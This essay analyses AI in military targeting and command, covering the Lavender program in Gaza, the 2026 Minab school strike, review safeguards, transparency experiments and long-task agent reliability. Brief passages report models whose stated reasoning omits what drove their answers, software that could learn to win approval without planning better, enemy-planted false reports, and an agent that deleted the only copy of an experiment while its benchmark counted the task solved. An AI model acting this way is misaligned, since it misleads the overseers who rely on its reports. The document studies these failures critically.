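In April 2024 the magazine *+972* published accounts by six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers of how the military relied on Lavender, a program that they said rated how likely people in Gaza were to be militants. At its peak, it had marked as many as 37,000 people. The officers said the military approved its wide use after a manual check of a sample found it about 90% accurate. One officer recalled spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts examined each target independently.

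Kahn and colleagues, citing later reporting, consider the claim that reviews lasted seconds "likely incorrect". They think Lavender's use reflected the levels of confidence commanders had accepted under Israel's rules of engagement. This contradicts the officers' accounts of how carefully people checked, but conflicts less with their accounts of who set the threshold, since the officers also told *+972* that the number of targets depended on the threshold their superiors set for counting someone as a militant.

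Lowering that threshold can raise the error rate without any change in the software. If the 1,000 people with the highest scores include 50 civilians and the next 1,000 include 250, an officer who lowers the threshold to include the second group raises the error rate from 5% to 15%. The analysts who receive the names may not know that anyone lowered it.

If the 20-second review happened as described, it would have caught few of these errors. It could reveal that Lavender had marked a woman by mistake, but not that it had confused a civil defence worker with a militant of the same name. Even deep distrust of Lavender would therefore have helped an analyst catch hardly any more errors.

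### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war with Iran, a missile strike destroyed much of the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that 156 civilians died, including 120 children, while Iranian state media counted 168 children and 14 adults dead. That day US forces struck more than 1,000 targets with Maven's help, about one every 86 seconds. According to CSIS, this was ten times what was possible before Maven.

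Satellite images show that the school was once part of a naval base and that walls and separate entrances divided the two by 2016. Eight munitions experts also reviewed a video for the Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026). The video appeared to show a Tomahawk, a US Navy cruise missile, hitting a building near the school. Neither Israel nor Iran has Tomahawks.

Other important details come from unnamed officials and letters from senators:

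- A preliminary military investigation found the United States responsible, officials told The New York Times (2026).
- The Defense Intelligence Agency's (DIA) target data still labelled the building as part of the base, and officers at US Central Command, which ran the campaign, reportedly turned it into coordinates without checking recent images, according to Just Security.
- An analyst noted in 2019 that the site seemed to have become a school, but wrote this in a tool with no connection to the targeting database. Later reviews did not correct the database either, according to reports cited in a letter from Senator Schiff's office (2026).
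- The targeting platform contained alerts that the intelligence was out of date, as The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) recounts. Cohen, in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, has sources who say senior commanders bypassed the warnings for "expediency".

The US government had not formally accepted blame by July, according to the Associated Press (2026), and the Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. President Trump first suggested that Iran might have fired the missile, and later acknowledged that old intelligence or an American mistake was possible. Israel denies any part in the strike. In September a UN fact-finding mission found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed war crimes in Iran, according to Global Issues' *UN fact-finding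 mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026). Associated Press' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* lists the school strike among the attacks the mission cited.

AI's role in the school strike is disputed, and none of the accounts cited here shows that software chose the school. O'Connor cites press reports that blame over-reliance on AI, old intelligence and ignored warnings. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, cites sources who blame the analysts who built the target list over many years. He thinks AI might have prevented the error, since even an internet search could have found the school. The Washington Post reports that Maven suggested targets, issued coordinates and ranked priorities for the campaign, but a former senior defence official told the paper that he would be surprised if the site had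 not already been on an older list. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, also describes Maven's role in the campaign as a whole.

If the reports are right, commanders relied too heavily on a database entry that people had failed to update and gave too little weight to a machine's warning that the entry was old. On the available evidence, "over-reliance on AI" describes this poorly, and pace and staffing explain it better than trust in AI does. The New York Times reports that Iran's navy had not been a top priority for the DIA, so few analysts may have been watching such sites. One person familiar with the process told the Washington Post that the volume of targets could have overwhelmed the staff, and three others thought older targets might not have gone through a new review.

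The reported decision to bypass the alerts is also hard to defend under the checking rule. An alert that the data are years old lowers p, and a crowded building makes L enormous. c should have been small, because a building does not move and, according to the senators, the administration spent weeks planning the war. If 1,000 targets each needed an hour's check, nine analysts working eight hours a day could have finished in two weeks. Reviewers normally rechecked targets 24 to 48 hours before a strike, Albergotti writes, but without comparing old and new images they would have had little reason to doubt the label. Such a review has a d close to zero for this error, even if many people sign off on it.

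### Remedies

Requiring a person to approve each strike is not enough, because the approving officer also needs time, independent information and the power to stop the strike. Mackiewicz (2026), in *AI, Human Judgment, And Decision Reliability In High‑Tempo Military Operations*, calls for mandatory human verification of lethal actions, but before Minab, American procedure already required people to vet and approve targets. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reported that witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control.

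A headquarters could protect time for checking by setting a minimum review time for each type of target and capping the number of targets it sends forward per hour according to how many reviewers are on duty. If half the reviewers were unavailable, the cap would halve, and the rest could still spend as long on each target. Lifting the cap should require a named senior officer's approval, so that commanders in a hurry cannot easily override it. The extra time will not help if reviewers spend it rereading the same database entry.

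Independent second sources address that problem. If two checks each catch 60% of errors and their mistakes are unrelated, together they catch 1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 84%. If both use the same outdated record, the second adds almost nothing. For a fixed target, the second source could be a recent image, or a search of public maps and listings by someone who has not seen the target's label. Software can now do much of this cheaply, but Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for features that prevent such harm. In Minab's case the second source existed, but two tools were not connected and no officer had the duty to act on the 2019 note. Senator Kaine's office (2026) has asked the Pentagon what formal procedure would have triggered a new review.

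Logs can help if they record the right things and someone reads them afterwards. *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement* (Brittain-Hale and Soldaat, 2026) proposes command records that log possible bias, audits of commanders' written reasoning, and exercises in which colleagues challenge a decision. If officers must explain only the recommendations they reject, rejecting takes more work than accepting, and tired officers will accept more. A better log would also cover a sample of acceptances and every dismissed warning, with the name of the person who dismissed it.

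Exercises with planted errors can measure d, which every other remedy tries to raise. If a staff finds 30 of 50 planted errors, the estimate of d is 0.6, with a 95% margin of roughly 0.46 to 0.74. With p at 0.95 and L at 100, a check is worth between 2.3 and 3.7, so it would be worth doing if the delay caused a loss of 2. The army could repeat the exercise with half the staff or at twice the pace to measure how those changes affect d. Airports already test baggage screeners by adding fictional weapons to X-ray images.

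Such tests probably overstate how alert people are in real operations. In a 2005 laboratory study by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching images missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when one in a hundred did. Planted errors should therefore be rare and spread over long exercises. Putting them into live operations would be dangerous unless a separate lock stopped anyone from firing on them.

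All of these remedies depend on someone finding out what happened after a strike. Lewis considers the lack of such checks a bigger risk than whether a person or a machine makes the decision. Cohen's sources say that by early July the Pentagon had not ordered a full DIA review of the intelligence on Minab, the third stage of its usual damage assessment. A US official replied that the separate investigation was meant to replace it. Cohen also reports that the DIA's director lost his job after such a review contradicted the president's claims about strikes on Iranian nuclear sites. After that, analysts may hesitate to report the next mistake, and nobody can estimate p without their reports.

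### When delay costs lives

Commanders can reply that checks can also lead to deaths, because an enemy launcher that survives for another ten minutes may fire. This is a good objection to any single rule for all targets. If the launcher has a 4% chance each minute of firing a missile that would kill 50 people, a three-minute check leads to about six deaths on average. If a wrong strike would kill ten people, and p and d are 0.95 and 0.6, the check prevents only 0.3 deaths on average, so the commander should fire.

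For a fixed target, by contrast, a check during planning takes only staff time. If an out-of-date warning lowers p to 0.9 and the target building may hold 150 people, the check saves nine lives on average. Even after the fighting starts, leaving a doubtful building for the next day may lose some surprise, but it seldom exposes anyone to immediate attack. The law of war also requires attackers to do what is feasible to verify that a target is military, even if skipping the check would save lives on average.

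The harm from delay is also easy to overestimate, since each postponed strike looks like a loss even though no one knows how much it would have helped to win the war. US forces had struck 13,000 targets after a month, and by July the head of Central Command had reportedly warned that the target list was mostly exhausted. Yet O'Connor was still describing an unfinished war in November. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused speed and scale with victory. If Feldstein is right, many of those strikes could have waited for a check with little military harm. A commander who believes a strike can't wait should record the reason before giving the order, so that reviewers can later compare it with what the target was doing.

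## What explanations commanders need and whether they help

A commander who records why a strike could not wait has explained only her own part in it. If software recommended the target, reviewers will also ask why that target was recommended. Other people will have had questions about the software before the reviewers do, and an answer that helps one person may be useless to another.

| Who asks, and when | Questions | An answer that would help |
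|---|---|---|
| Commander, before handing over a task | What can it do? When does it fail? | Test results for each kind of terrain and weather, with a list of conditions nobody has tested |
| Operator, while the machine acts | What is it doing? What will it do next? How sure is it? | One line on a screen that changes when the plan changes |
| Staff officer, comparing plans | Why this plan? What would change it? | The two best plans side by side, and the fact that would reverse their order |
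| Investigator, afterwards | What information did it have? Who approved the action? | A log of inputs, times, software versions and names |

The commander's questions are about the machine in general, so a good explanation of one recommendation helps her little. Knowing where the machine gets its information helps her more. In *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact*, a review for Australia's defence science agency, Bhaskara (2017) gives the example of a robot that locates emergencies by combining satellite images with ground sensors. An operator who knows this can take over when someone has tampered with the sensors.

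*Transparent and Explainable Agents for Human-Agent Teaming* (Verhagen, 2026) distinguishes disclosing information from clarifying it. An operator watching three drones mostly needs disclosure, because he has no time for reasons unless something looks wrong. A staff officer choosing between two plans needs clarification. An investigator reviewing a strike needs a log that keeps sensor readings separate from the software's inferences, since an agent's memory can mix the two. If she asks a language model a month later why it recommended the strike, it will write a new explanation, which can't replace the log.

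McCarthy, Asiala and colleagues (2023), in *Improving the State of the Art for Training Human-AI Teams*, asked 12 people with military backgrounds and command experience, all employees of one company, Sonalysts, what would make them trust or distrust an autonomous teammate. The most common answer, given by only three people, was understanding the agent's decision logic. Two mentioned a history of good performance, and two wanted a signal when a problem was outside the agent's limits. Respondents also said that erratic or surprising actions would damage their trust.

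The respondents rated a list of features from 1 to 5, and keeping teammates informed of progress and changes scored highest (4.67). Accepting new guidance scored 4.50, and warning people about conditions where the agent was likely to fail scored 4.25. These are mostly the operator's needs. But the respondents had little or no experience with autonomous agents, and the list described features for a research simulator, so the survey is more useful for suggesting questions than for ranking the answers.

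### A briefing in three levels

In 2014 Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory proposed the situation awareness-based agent transparency model, which sorts the information an agent should show. Transparency is how far an agent shows its state, reasons, forecasts and uncertainty while it works. Situation awareness, in the engineer Mica Endsley's 1995 theory, means perceiving what is around you, understanding what it means and predicting what will happen next. The model has a level of information to support each of these three abilities.

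Suppose the colonel's planning software proposes a route for a supply vehicle. Its message to the transport officer could grow like this:

- Level 1, state and goal: "Vehicle 3 is at the fuel point. Goal: reach B Company by 05:00. Plan: take the east track."
- Level 2 adds the reasoning: "The main road is 20 minutes shorter, but a scout reported a mine on it at 01:10. The order puts safety before speed."
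- Level 3 adds the forecast and its uncertainty: "Expected arrival: 04:40. Chance of arriving by 05:00: 80%. The latest depth reading at the ford is from before yesterday's rain."

With Level 1 alone, the officer can approve the plan or refuse it, but he has little to base the choice on. Level 2 lets him notice that the software has no record of something he knows, that engineers cleared the mine at 02:00. Without that fact, the software may be wrong even if it compared the two routes perfectly. Level 3 shows him that if he has one scout to spare, the scout should go to the ford.

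Not every message needs to include all the levels. Bhaskara notes that Chen and colleagues thought an operator with very little time might need only the proposed action and its expected result. That suits an operator whose vehicle is about to hit an obstacle, but it would leave the transport officer unaware of the mine report.

### Experiments on the three levels

Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management*, tested the model with college students. The work supported IMPACT, a research project of several US military services on defending a base with uncrewed aircraft, ground vehicles and boats. For each mission, an agent suggested a preferred plan and an alternative, and the participant chose one. Everyone completed eight missions at each of three levels of transparency. In three of every eight missions the preferred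 plan was wrong because of outside information, such as the commander's intent or an intelligence message. Bhaskara gives the results, from which the figures in the first row follow:

| What the agent showed | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Plan only | About 76% | About 55% |
| Plan and reasons | 87% | 67% |
| Plan, reasons and uncertainty | 89% | 81% |

A participant who accepted every recommendation would have been right in 63% of missions. At these rates, participants were right in about 68% of missions when they saw only the plan, 80% when they also saw the reasons for it, and 86% when they saw uncertainty information as well. Reasons helped participants judge both right and wrong advice. Uncertainty information hardly changed how they treated right advice, but it made them much better at catching wrong advice. Neither workload nor response time increased.

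This is the best result for the model, but it depends on how the experiment produced errors. The agent was wrong because it lacked information that the participant had just read, just as the planning software lacked the news about the mine. A list of the agent's reasons shows where such a gap is. The list would help less if nobody present had the information needed to notice the error.

In *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (2017), Wright, Chen and colleagues ran a harder test for the Army. Sixty people, aged 18 to 32 and recruited through the University of Central Florida, guided a simulated convoy of three vehicles on three missions of about half an hour each. They had to watch for threats and answer messages from headquarters while an agent recommended route changes. Six of its 18 recommendations were wrong. One group of 20 saw only the recommendation. Another also saw a reason, such as dense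 fog in the area. The third saw the reason and the age of the report behind it, such as one hour or six.

| Message contained | Wrong advice accepted, out of 6 | Right advice rejected, out of 12 | Average decision time | Trust score (12 to 84) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation | 3.25 | 0.85 | 7.6 seconds | 58.6 |
| Recommendation and reason | 1.14 | 1.10 | 7.5 seconds | 54.4 |
| Recommendation, reason and age of report | 2.65 | 0.75 | 8.1 seconds | 61.6 |

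When the agent's advice came with a reason of a few words, people accepted wrong advice almost two thirds less often. Adding the report's age undid most of that gain. Differences in decision time and in how often people rejected right advice were not statistically reliable, and neither questionnaires nor eye-tracking showed a clear difference in workload. The group that saw only the reason accepted wrong advice least often and reported the least trust, though its trust score was reliably lower only than that of the group that also saw the report's age. Because the agent was wrong a third of the time, this lower trust was probably better calibrated.

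Wright and colleagues think the age of the report hurt because its meaning was ambiguous. Participants had no rule for deciding whether a four-hour-old report of fog was still good. Software should still show the age of its information, which was the most important fact about the database entry for the school in Minab. A more useful message would also state what the age implies, for example that the report is six hours old and fog in this valley usually lifts within three hours.

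In a second experiment, the map showed hazards on the suggested route as well as the current one. The agent's reasons now had little effect on how often people accepted wrong advice. This fits the explanation from the vehicle example that people gain less from a message that repeats facts they can already see. Individual differences also mattered more. People less prone to complacency did better than others when the agent gave reasons.

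Other tests of the model gave different results about what to add after the reasons. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) reviews several of them. In a follow-up to the IMPACT experiment, Stowers and colleagues separated forecasts from uncertainty. Participants again did best when they saw both, but they took longer to decide. In an experiment with a robot that carries supplies for an infantry squad, people predicted the robot's future state better when its display included forecasts, but adding uncertainty gave no further benefit. An earlier study of target classification found that showing uncertainty improved accuracy and trust but slowed decisions and increased workload.

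Bhaskara concludes that some transparency helps and too much can hurt. But the highest level of transparency meant different things in different experiments. In one it added uncertainty, in another the age of a report, and in a third a forecast of fuel use. Participants who saw the fuel forecast used more fuel than those who saw only the reasons. These results suggest that each item should be included only if it improves a decision, but they don't show how much information is enough for an officer.

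These findings show little about the drawbacks of explanations in combat. In the convoy experiment, the simulation paused once a participant had acknowledged a recommendation, so reading slowly did no harm. The agents were also wrong in 33% to 38% of cases, and people tend to check less carefully when errors are rarer.

### When explanations make wrong advice more convincing

Later experiments also found that transparency helps. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), participants chose which uncrewed vehicle to send on a mission, with advice from automation that could be wrong. Transparency made them better at deciding when to follow the advice, but information about the automation's confidence did not. However, the article notes that transparency can make people more inclined to agree with advice in general.

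In a 2021 study of non-military tasks, Gagan Bansal and colleagues gave people AI advice on the tone of reviews and on questions from a law-school entrance test. Explanations made people more likely to accept the advice, whether it was right or wrong. Participants apparently took an explanation as a sign that the AI was competent.

An average can hide this effect. Suppose the colonel's software makes 100 recommendations, 80 of them right, and compare what her staff does with and without a persuasive paragraph of reasons:

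| | Without reasons | With reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted | 64 of 80 | 76 of 80 |
| Wrong recommendations accepted | 8 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| Correct decisions in total | 76 | 82 |
| Total loss | 96 | 144 |

The last row uses an assumed penalty of 10 points for accepting a wrong recommendation and 1 point for rejecting a right one. The staff makes more correct decisions with the reasons, and a supplier could truthfully advertise the improvement. But the battalion is worse off, because the staff also accepts more wrong recommendations, which carry the larger penalty. Anyone testing an explanation should therefore report the acceptance of right and wrong advice separately, as Mercado and colleagues did.

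Explanations help most when they reveal something about the machine's limits. Barnes, Chen and Hill (2017), in *Humans and Autonomy*, describe a simulation in which a robot explained its decisions in text. Preliminary results suggested that people who understood the basis of a decision followed bad advice less often and used the robot more appropriately, even when its abilities were poor.

Across studies, the average benefit of explanation looks small. Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) pooled 106 experiments in which people worked with AI, most of them outside the military. On average, the person and the AI together did worse than the better of the two would have done alone, and explanations from the AI made no significant difference to this. This is evidence against the assumption that any explanation is better than none, but it doesn't contradict the convoy result, because the average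 combines many tasks and kinds of explanation.

In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues found that letting operators choose how much information to see did not make them more accurate than a fixed setting did. A headquarters can therefore choose one format and train everyone on it, at least until there is better evidence for letting operators choose.

The results may also transfer badly to the agents armies are now buying. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* reports three experiments on people supervising an automated plant. Showing people what the automation was doing helped when the automation controlled individual components, but the benefit disappeared when software carried out whole procedures and had its own displays. An agent that plans a resupply, books the vehicle and reroutes a drone to cover it is more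 like the software that carried out whole procedures.

### Reasons that did not produce the answer

The transport officer's check works only if the mine is the actual reason the software chose the east track. Conventional planning software can meet this condition because it scores each route, and the display can list the parts of the score that decided the choice. A language model writes its explanation as it writes everything else, by generating a plausible continuation piece by piece, so the explanation may not match the computation that produced the answer.

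In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic traced how the model Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One set of internal features approximated the sum while another worked out the last digit, and the two combined to give the correct answer, 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, its reply described the school method of carrying the one, which was not the method they had traced.

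Reasoning models write out a chain of steps before they answer. This text is better evidence than an explanation written afterwards, because the model generates its answer from it, but it can still leave things out. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic researchers added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a note that a professor favoured a certain answer. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written steps mentioned the hint 25% of the time, and those of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model, 39%. Explanations that left out the hint were on average longer than those that mentioned it, so an officer should not take length as a sign that an explanation is complete.

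In a headquarters, a hint might be an email from the general saying he likes the east track. A model could recommend the track because of the email but cite the mine as its reason. The mine might be real and the reason sound, so nobody reading the explanation would have grounds for suspicion. But if the general's preference rested on last week's map, the staff would be checking the mine instead of the map.

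The evaluator METR got more encouraging results in 2025 when it repeated the hint test with hints that a model could use only by working through several steps. The written reasoning almost always revealed these hints. A model can follow "the professor says A" without writing anything down, but it needs to write out the steps of a complicated calculation. This suggests that written reasoning is more informative about long plans than about quick preferences, although a long plan may contain many quick preferences.

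Iván Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) looked for the problem without planting hints. They asked models whether one thing was larger than another and then reversed the question. Some models answered "yes" to both questions and gave a plausible argument each time. This happened with 13% of question pairs for GPT-4o-mini, a small model, but with well under 1% for the best reasoning models tested.

Developers have since replaced all of these models, so the percentages don't describe the systems a headquarters would use today. But current language models still produce their explanations as text, so the same reason for doubt applies. Before relying on such explanations, an army should run the hint and reversal tests on its own system, with its own kinds of documents, and repeat them after each update.

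### What a staff can check instead

An officer can test whether a recommendation is sound without knowing how the model produced it, and can start by checking the sources. If the software cites a mine on the main road, it should link to the scout's report, with the time and grid reference. In a few seconds, the officer can open the link and see whether the report exists, whether it concerns that road, and whether a second report that seems to confirm it is a copy of the first.

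He can test the assumptions by changing them. If he removes the mine report and runs the planner again, the recommendation should switch to the main road. If the planner still recommends the east track, either the mine report did not decide the recommendation or another reason was enough without it. He should run each version several times, since a language model's output can vary. This test relies on what the model does, so the model doesn't have to describe itself correctly.

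Comparing options is useful for the same reason. The staff can ask the agent for the strongest case for the main road, or list the two routes in the opposite order. If the agent's preference changes with the order, that preference is worthless. Barnes and colleagues note that operators in the IMPACT project could not follow the agent's processing, but could compare its plans on a chart of trade-offs such as fuel and time to target. A staff officer who sees that the main road saves 20 minutes and that the company can wait for an hour has most of the information he needs to choose a route.

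Past accuracy is the only one of these checks that takes months to prepare. Suppose the software has forecast an 80% chance of a vehicle arriving on time on 50 earlier occasions. If the forecasts are good, about 40 of those vehicles should have arrived on time, and fewer than 34 would be surprising. If only 31 did, the officer should read "80%" as closer to 60%, however good the software's reasons sound. The officer needs a separate record for each set of conditions, for the same reason that the colonel needed separate counts for tanks in the open and tanks among decoys.

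A watch officer may have time to check only the link to the source. The staff can do the rest earlier in the day by varying the assumptions behind a standing plan and writing down which facts would overturn it. At night, the officer then needs to check only two or three facts and doesn't have to read a long explanation.

### Explanation from people to machines

The officer who knows about the cleared mine has to get that fact into the software. If he overrules the software by typing only "ignore the mine", it may drop one hazard for one vehicle, or it may start ignoring all mines. If he explains why he is overruling it, by typing "engineers cleared the main road at 02:00", it can correct the map for every vehicle that night, and someone can check the claim.

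*Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* proposes extending the three-level model so that people and agents share their goals, reasons and forecasts with each other. In 2018 this was difficult in practice because a chat box would have needed either a lot of operator training or strong language abilities in the machine. Language models have largely removed that obstacle. A language model may still misinterpret the officer's remark, but he can check by having it restate what it changed and which plans are affected, as a subordinate would in a confirmation brief.

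Bhaskara also describes Joseph Lyons's proposal that a robot should show what it assumes about the person working with it, including who is responsible for each task and whether that person seems tired. In a headquarters, this could help staff notice that the software assumes a named officer is reviewing its transfers when he went off shift an hour ago.

The most ambitious recent proposal is Maathuis and Cools (2025), in *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations*. In their model, a person and an AI agent learn from each other throughout an operation. The agent supplies reasons, confidence levels and alternatives, and the person supplies corrections and ethical limits. Six quantities rise and fall together: the person's expertise, the agent's competence, their shared picture of the situation, trust, the agent's authority and the person's workload. The equation for the person's learning,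 for example, is

rate of learning = α × feedback from the agent − β × workload

where α and β are constants that set the strength of each effect.

Maathuis and Cools ran the model on an invented case in which a planning cell has an hour to decide whether a cyberattack on a coastal city's air defences would do excessive harm to civilians. The air defences share networks with hospitals and shipping. In the simulation, the person and the agent both learned during the first 30 minutes, and the agent was cautiously given more authority. Trust then collapsed because the situation was so uncertain, and the agent's authority fell too.

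No people took part in this test. The researchers set the quality of the agent's explanations at 0.75 and the quality of the person's corrections at 0.65, and their equations assume that feedback produces learning. The simulation can show what follows from that assumption, including that the arrangement may be fragile, but it can't show whether officers learn from such explanations or whether an agent learns the right lesson from officers' corrections.

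There is little evidence from people. Maathuis and Cools cite an experiment with a human-robot search-and-rescue team in which structured exercises in mutual learning improved people's understanding of the robot but did not necessarily improve the team's performance. Barnes and colleagues describe a simulation in which nine people with combat experience in the Israeli military marked up drone images to direct the drone's next move, and received marked-up images in return. They found the method workable. But a human operator played the intelligent drone, so the experiment tested a way for people to exchange images with each other.

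Two-way explanation also carries a risk that one-way explanation lacks. Software that learns which arguments the colonel accepts could become better at producing those arguments without becoming better at planning. She would approve more of its plans, and this would look like growing mutual understanding. To tell the difference, her staff would have to compare the plans with what happened afterwards and occasionally show the software's advice to an officer it has never worked with.

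### Explanation or a good record

Some people think we expect too much explanation from machines. In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London argued that medicine has long relied on treatments nobody understood. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone discovered how it acts, because they could see that it worked. On this view, carefully measuring a program's accuracy matters more than explaining its reasons, and insisting on an explanation may mean rejecting the more accurate program.

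Armies also accept expert judgment without reasons. The psychologist Gary Klein interviewed a fire lieutenant who had ordered his crew out of a burning house moments before the floor collapsed. The lieutenant could not say how he knew and credited a sixth sense, so a commander who had demanded reasons on the spot would have lost the crew. Klein's questioning later revealed that the fire had been too hot and too quiet, and had not responded to water, because it was burning in the basement.

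People's stated reasons can be as unreliable as a language model's. In a study Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported in 1977, shoppers compared identical pairs of stockings and strongly favoured the pair on the far right. When the researchers asked why, the shoppers talked about quality, and none of them mentioned position. If an army trusts officers despite this weakness, it seems unfair to hold software to a higher standard.

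The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin disagreed, also in 2019, arguing that people should use models simple enough to understand directly for high-stakes decisions, because an explanation added to an opaque model may misrepresent it. She also disputes that simple models have to be less accurate. Her best examples use tables of well-defined facts, such as a person's age and criminal record, but it is less clear that a simple model could interpret drone video or draft a plan of attack.

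US policy requires less than the word "explainable" or Rudin would suggest. The 2012 version of Directive 3000.09, which Barnes and colleagues quote, required an autonomous weapon's interface to be "readily understandable to trained operators" and to give traceable feedback on the weapon's status. This is mostly Level 1 information, so a weapon could comply without displaying any reason for its choice of target.

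The comparison with aspirin depends on how much testing can cover. Millions of people have taken aspirin, and their bodies don't change to defeat it. Missile defences come fairly close to this, since a navy can fire hundreds of practice rounds and score every one. A crew with seconds to act also has nothing but the system's proven record in matching conditions to rely on, so requiring an explanation before each shot would only add danger.

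A recommendation to move the screening platoon an hour before an attack has no comparable record. Few attacks are similar enough to be counted together, the enemy is trying to create a situation that nobody tested, and the outcome rarely shows whether another choice would have been better. The colonel needs reasons so that she can combine them with what she knows about the situation that morning, even if they don't accurately describe how the software reached its recommendation. If one of the software's reasons is that no other unit depends on the platoon, she can call the company commander and find out that one does.

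The human expert also differs from the software in ways that matter for this dispute. The lieutenant had earned his reputation over years among people who knew him, and he was standing on the same floor as his crew. Klein could find out which cues the lieutenant had used by asking him afterwards, whereas a language model's answers to the same questions may be made up. The software's good record may come from a version the supplier has since replaced.

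Explanations may also lead people to take more moral responsibility for their decisions. Verhagen found this effect in ethically sensitive situations when agents explained the possible consequences. A reliable program that gives no explanations might produce equally good decisions on average, but officers may feel that the decisions were never theirs. The law and the army will hold them responsible either way, so a system that recommends the use of force should at least show them who is likely to be harmed if they agree.

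## Why agents are hard to predict and what testing can show

A program's past behavior shows what it will do in the future only if the program, its task and its surroundings stay much the same. An agent can behave differently than it has before for at least six reasons, and the colonel can measure some of them much better than others before an operation.

| Source of surprise | Example in the colonel's headquarters | What she can measure beforehand |
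|---|---|---|
| Random variation | The same question produces two different plans | How much the plans differ, by repeating the question |
| Unfamiliar conditions | The river floods for the first time since the army bought the software | Performance in the conditions that testers thought to include |
| Change over time | The agent carries over conclusions from last week's battle, or the supplier updates it | The effect of an announced update, by repeating the tests; the effect of memory only in part |
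| A reinterpreted goal | The agent starts to put speed above keeping the bridge intact | Behaviour in test cases that put the goal under pressure |
| Interaction among agents | The fuel agent and the route agent assume different departure times | Behaviour of the complete team, though not from tests of each agent alone |
| Enemy deception | The enemy plants a false report where the agent will find it | Resistance to the tricks that testers have tried |

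Random variation is the easiest to measure because it only takes repeated tests, but measuring rare failures takes many runs. If an agent completes 300 independent test runs without a serious failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as 1%, since the 95% upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of runs. If forty battalions each gave the agent 50 tasks a day, a 1% rate would mean about 20 serious failures a day.

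Deception is the hardest thing to test for, because the enemy can look for weaknesses the testers missed. If a trick fails to fool the agent in a test, that shows only that the trick did not work that time.

### How errors build up over a long task

An agent that arranges a resupply might read the request, check the stock, find a vehicle, plan a route and warn the units along it. Suppose each of n steps succeeds with probability p, the steps are independent, and one wrong step ruins the task. Then

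chance of success = pⁿ

If each step succeeds 99% of the time, a 20-step task succeeds about 82% of the time, a 50-step task about 61%, and a 69-step task slightly less than half the time. For a 50-step task to succeed 95% of the time, each step would have to succeed about 99.9% of the time.

The steps in a long task usually depend on one another. If an agent misreads a grid reference at step 3, it may carry out every later step competently for the wrong place. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, studied 2,518 runs in which agents repaired software, operated computers or analysed scientific data. In the software tasks, agents got 3.0% of steps wrong after a correct step and 40.4% after a wrong one. In the computer tasks, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%. Part of the increase may come from tasks that are hard throughout,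 where consecutive errors are more likely even if one doesn't cause the next.

Clustered errors make the average error rate misleading. The software figures imply that a little under 5% of steps are wrong overall. If those errors were independent, fewer than 40% of 20-step runs would be error-free, but with the clustering that Rahman and colleagues found, about 54% would be (0.97²⁰). A headquarters would therefore see more flawless plans than the average suggests, but also more plans with several errors.

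A wrong step does not always ruin the task either. The software agents overlooked their first mistake in 76% of cases but still solved the task 72% of the time, because a failed test or an error message alerted them. The computer-use agents usually noticed their mistakes but solved the task only 19% of the time, since they had little feedback on whether a repair had worked. Military tasks include some steps that give clear feedback and others that don't. An agent that books a vehicle that doesn't exist will probably get an error message, but it gets no such warning if it misunderstands which company needs the fuel first.

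Agents can also make errors at a higher rate on longer tasks. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports that models make more mistakes when the record they are working from contains their own earlier mistakes. In an experiment described in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), researchers gave a model the second half of a 48-step task as a separate task, starting from the correct halfway result. The error rate fell back to the level of a short task. The experiment cannot show whether this was because the list of steps was shorter or because the model's earlier reasoning was absent. Either way, the result suggests dividing a long task at points where someone can confirm the work so far.

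So the formula can underestimate success, because agents recover from some errors, or overestimate it, because agents may do worse on later steps. The only way to find out which is to test complete tasks and examine the steps as well as the outcome. In 84% of the failed software and computer runs, the last step looked correct. Some runs that passed had done serious harm. In one, an agent that had run out of disk space deleted the only copy of a long experiment, and the benchmark counted the task as solved.

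*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined 95 failed runs by teams of agents. The original error typically appeared 18% of the way through. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the task failed, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. This suggests that long tasks should be checked early. But because the study covered only failures, it leaves out runs that succeeded after an agent noticed the evidence and corrected the error. Wang and colleagues used a language model to classify the errors, though they could compare its judgments with human labels for most of the runs.

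### What a test takes for granted

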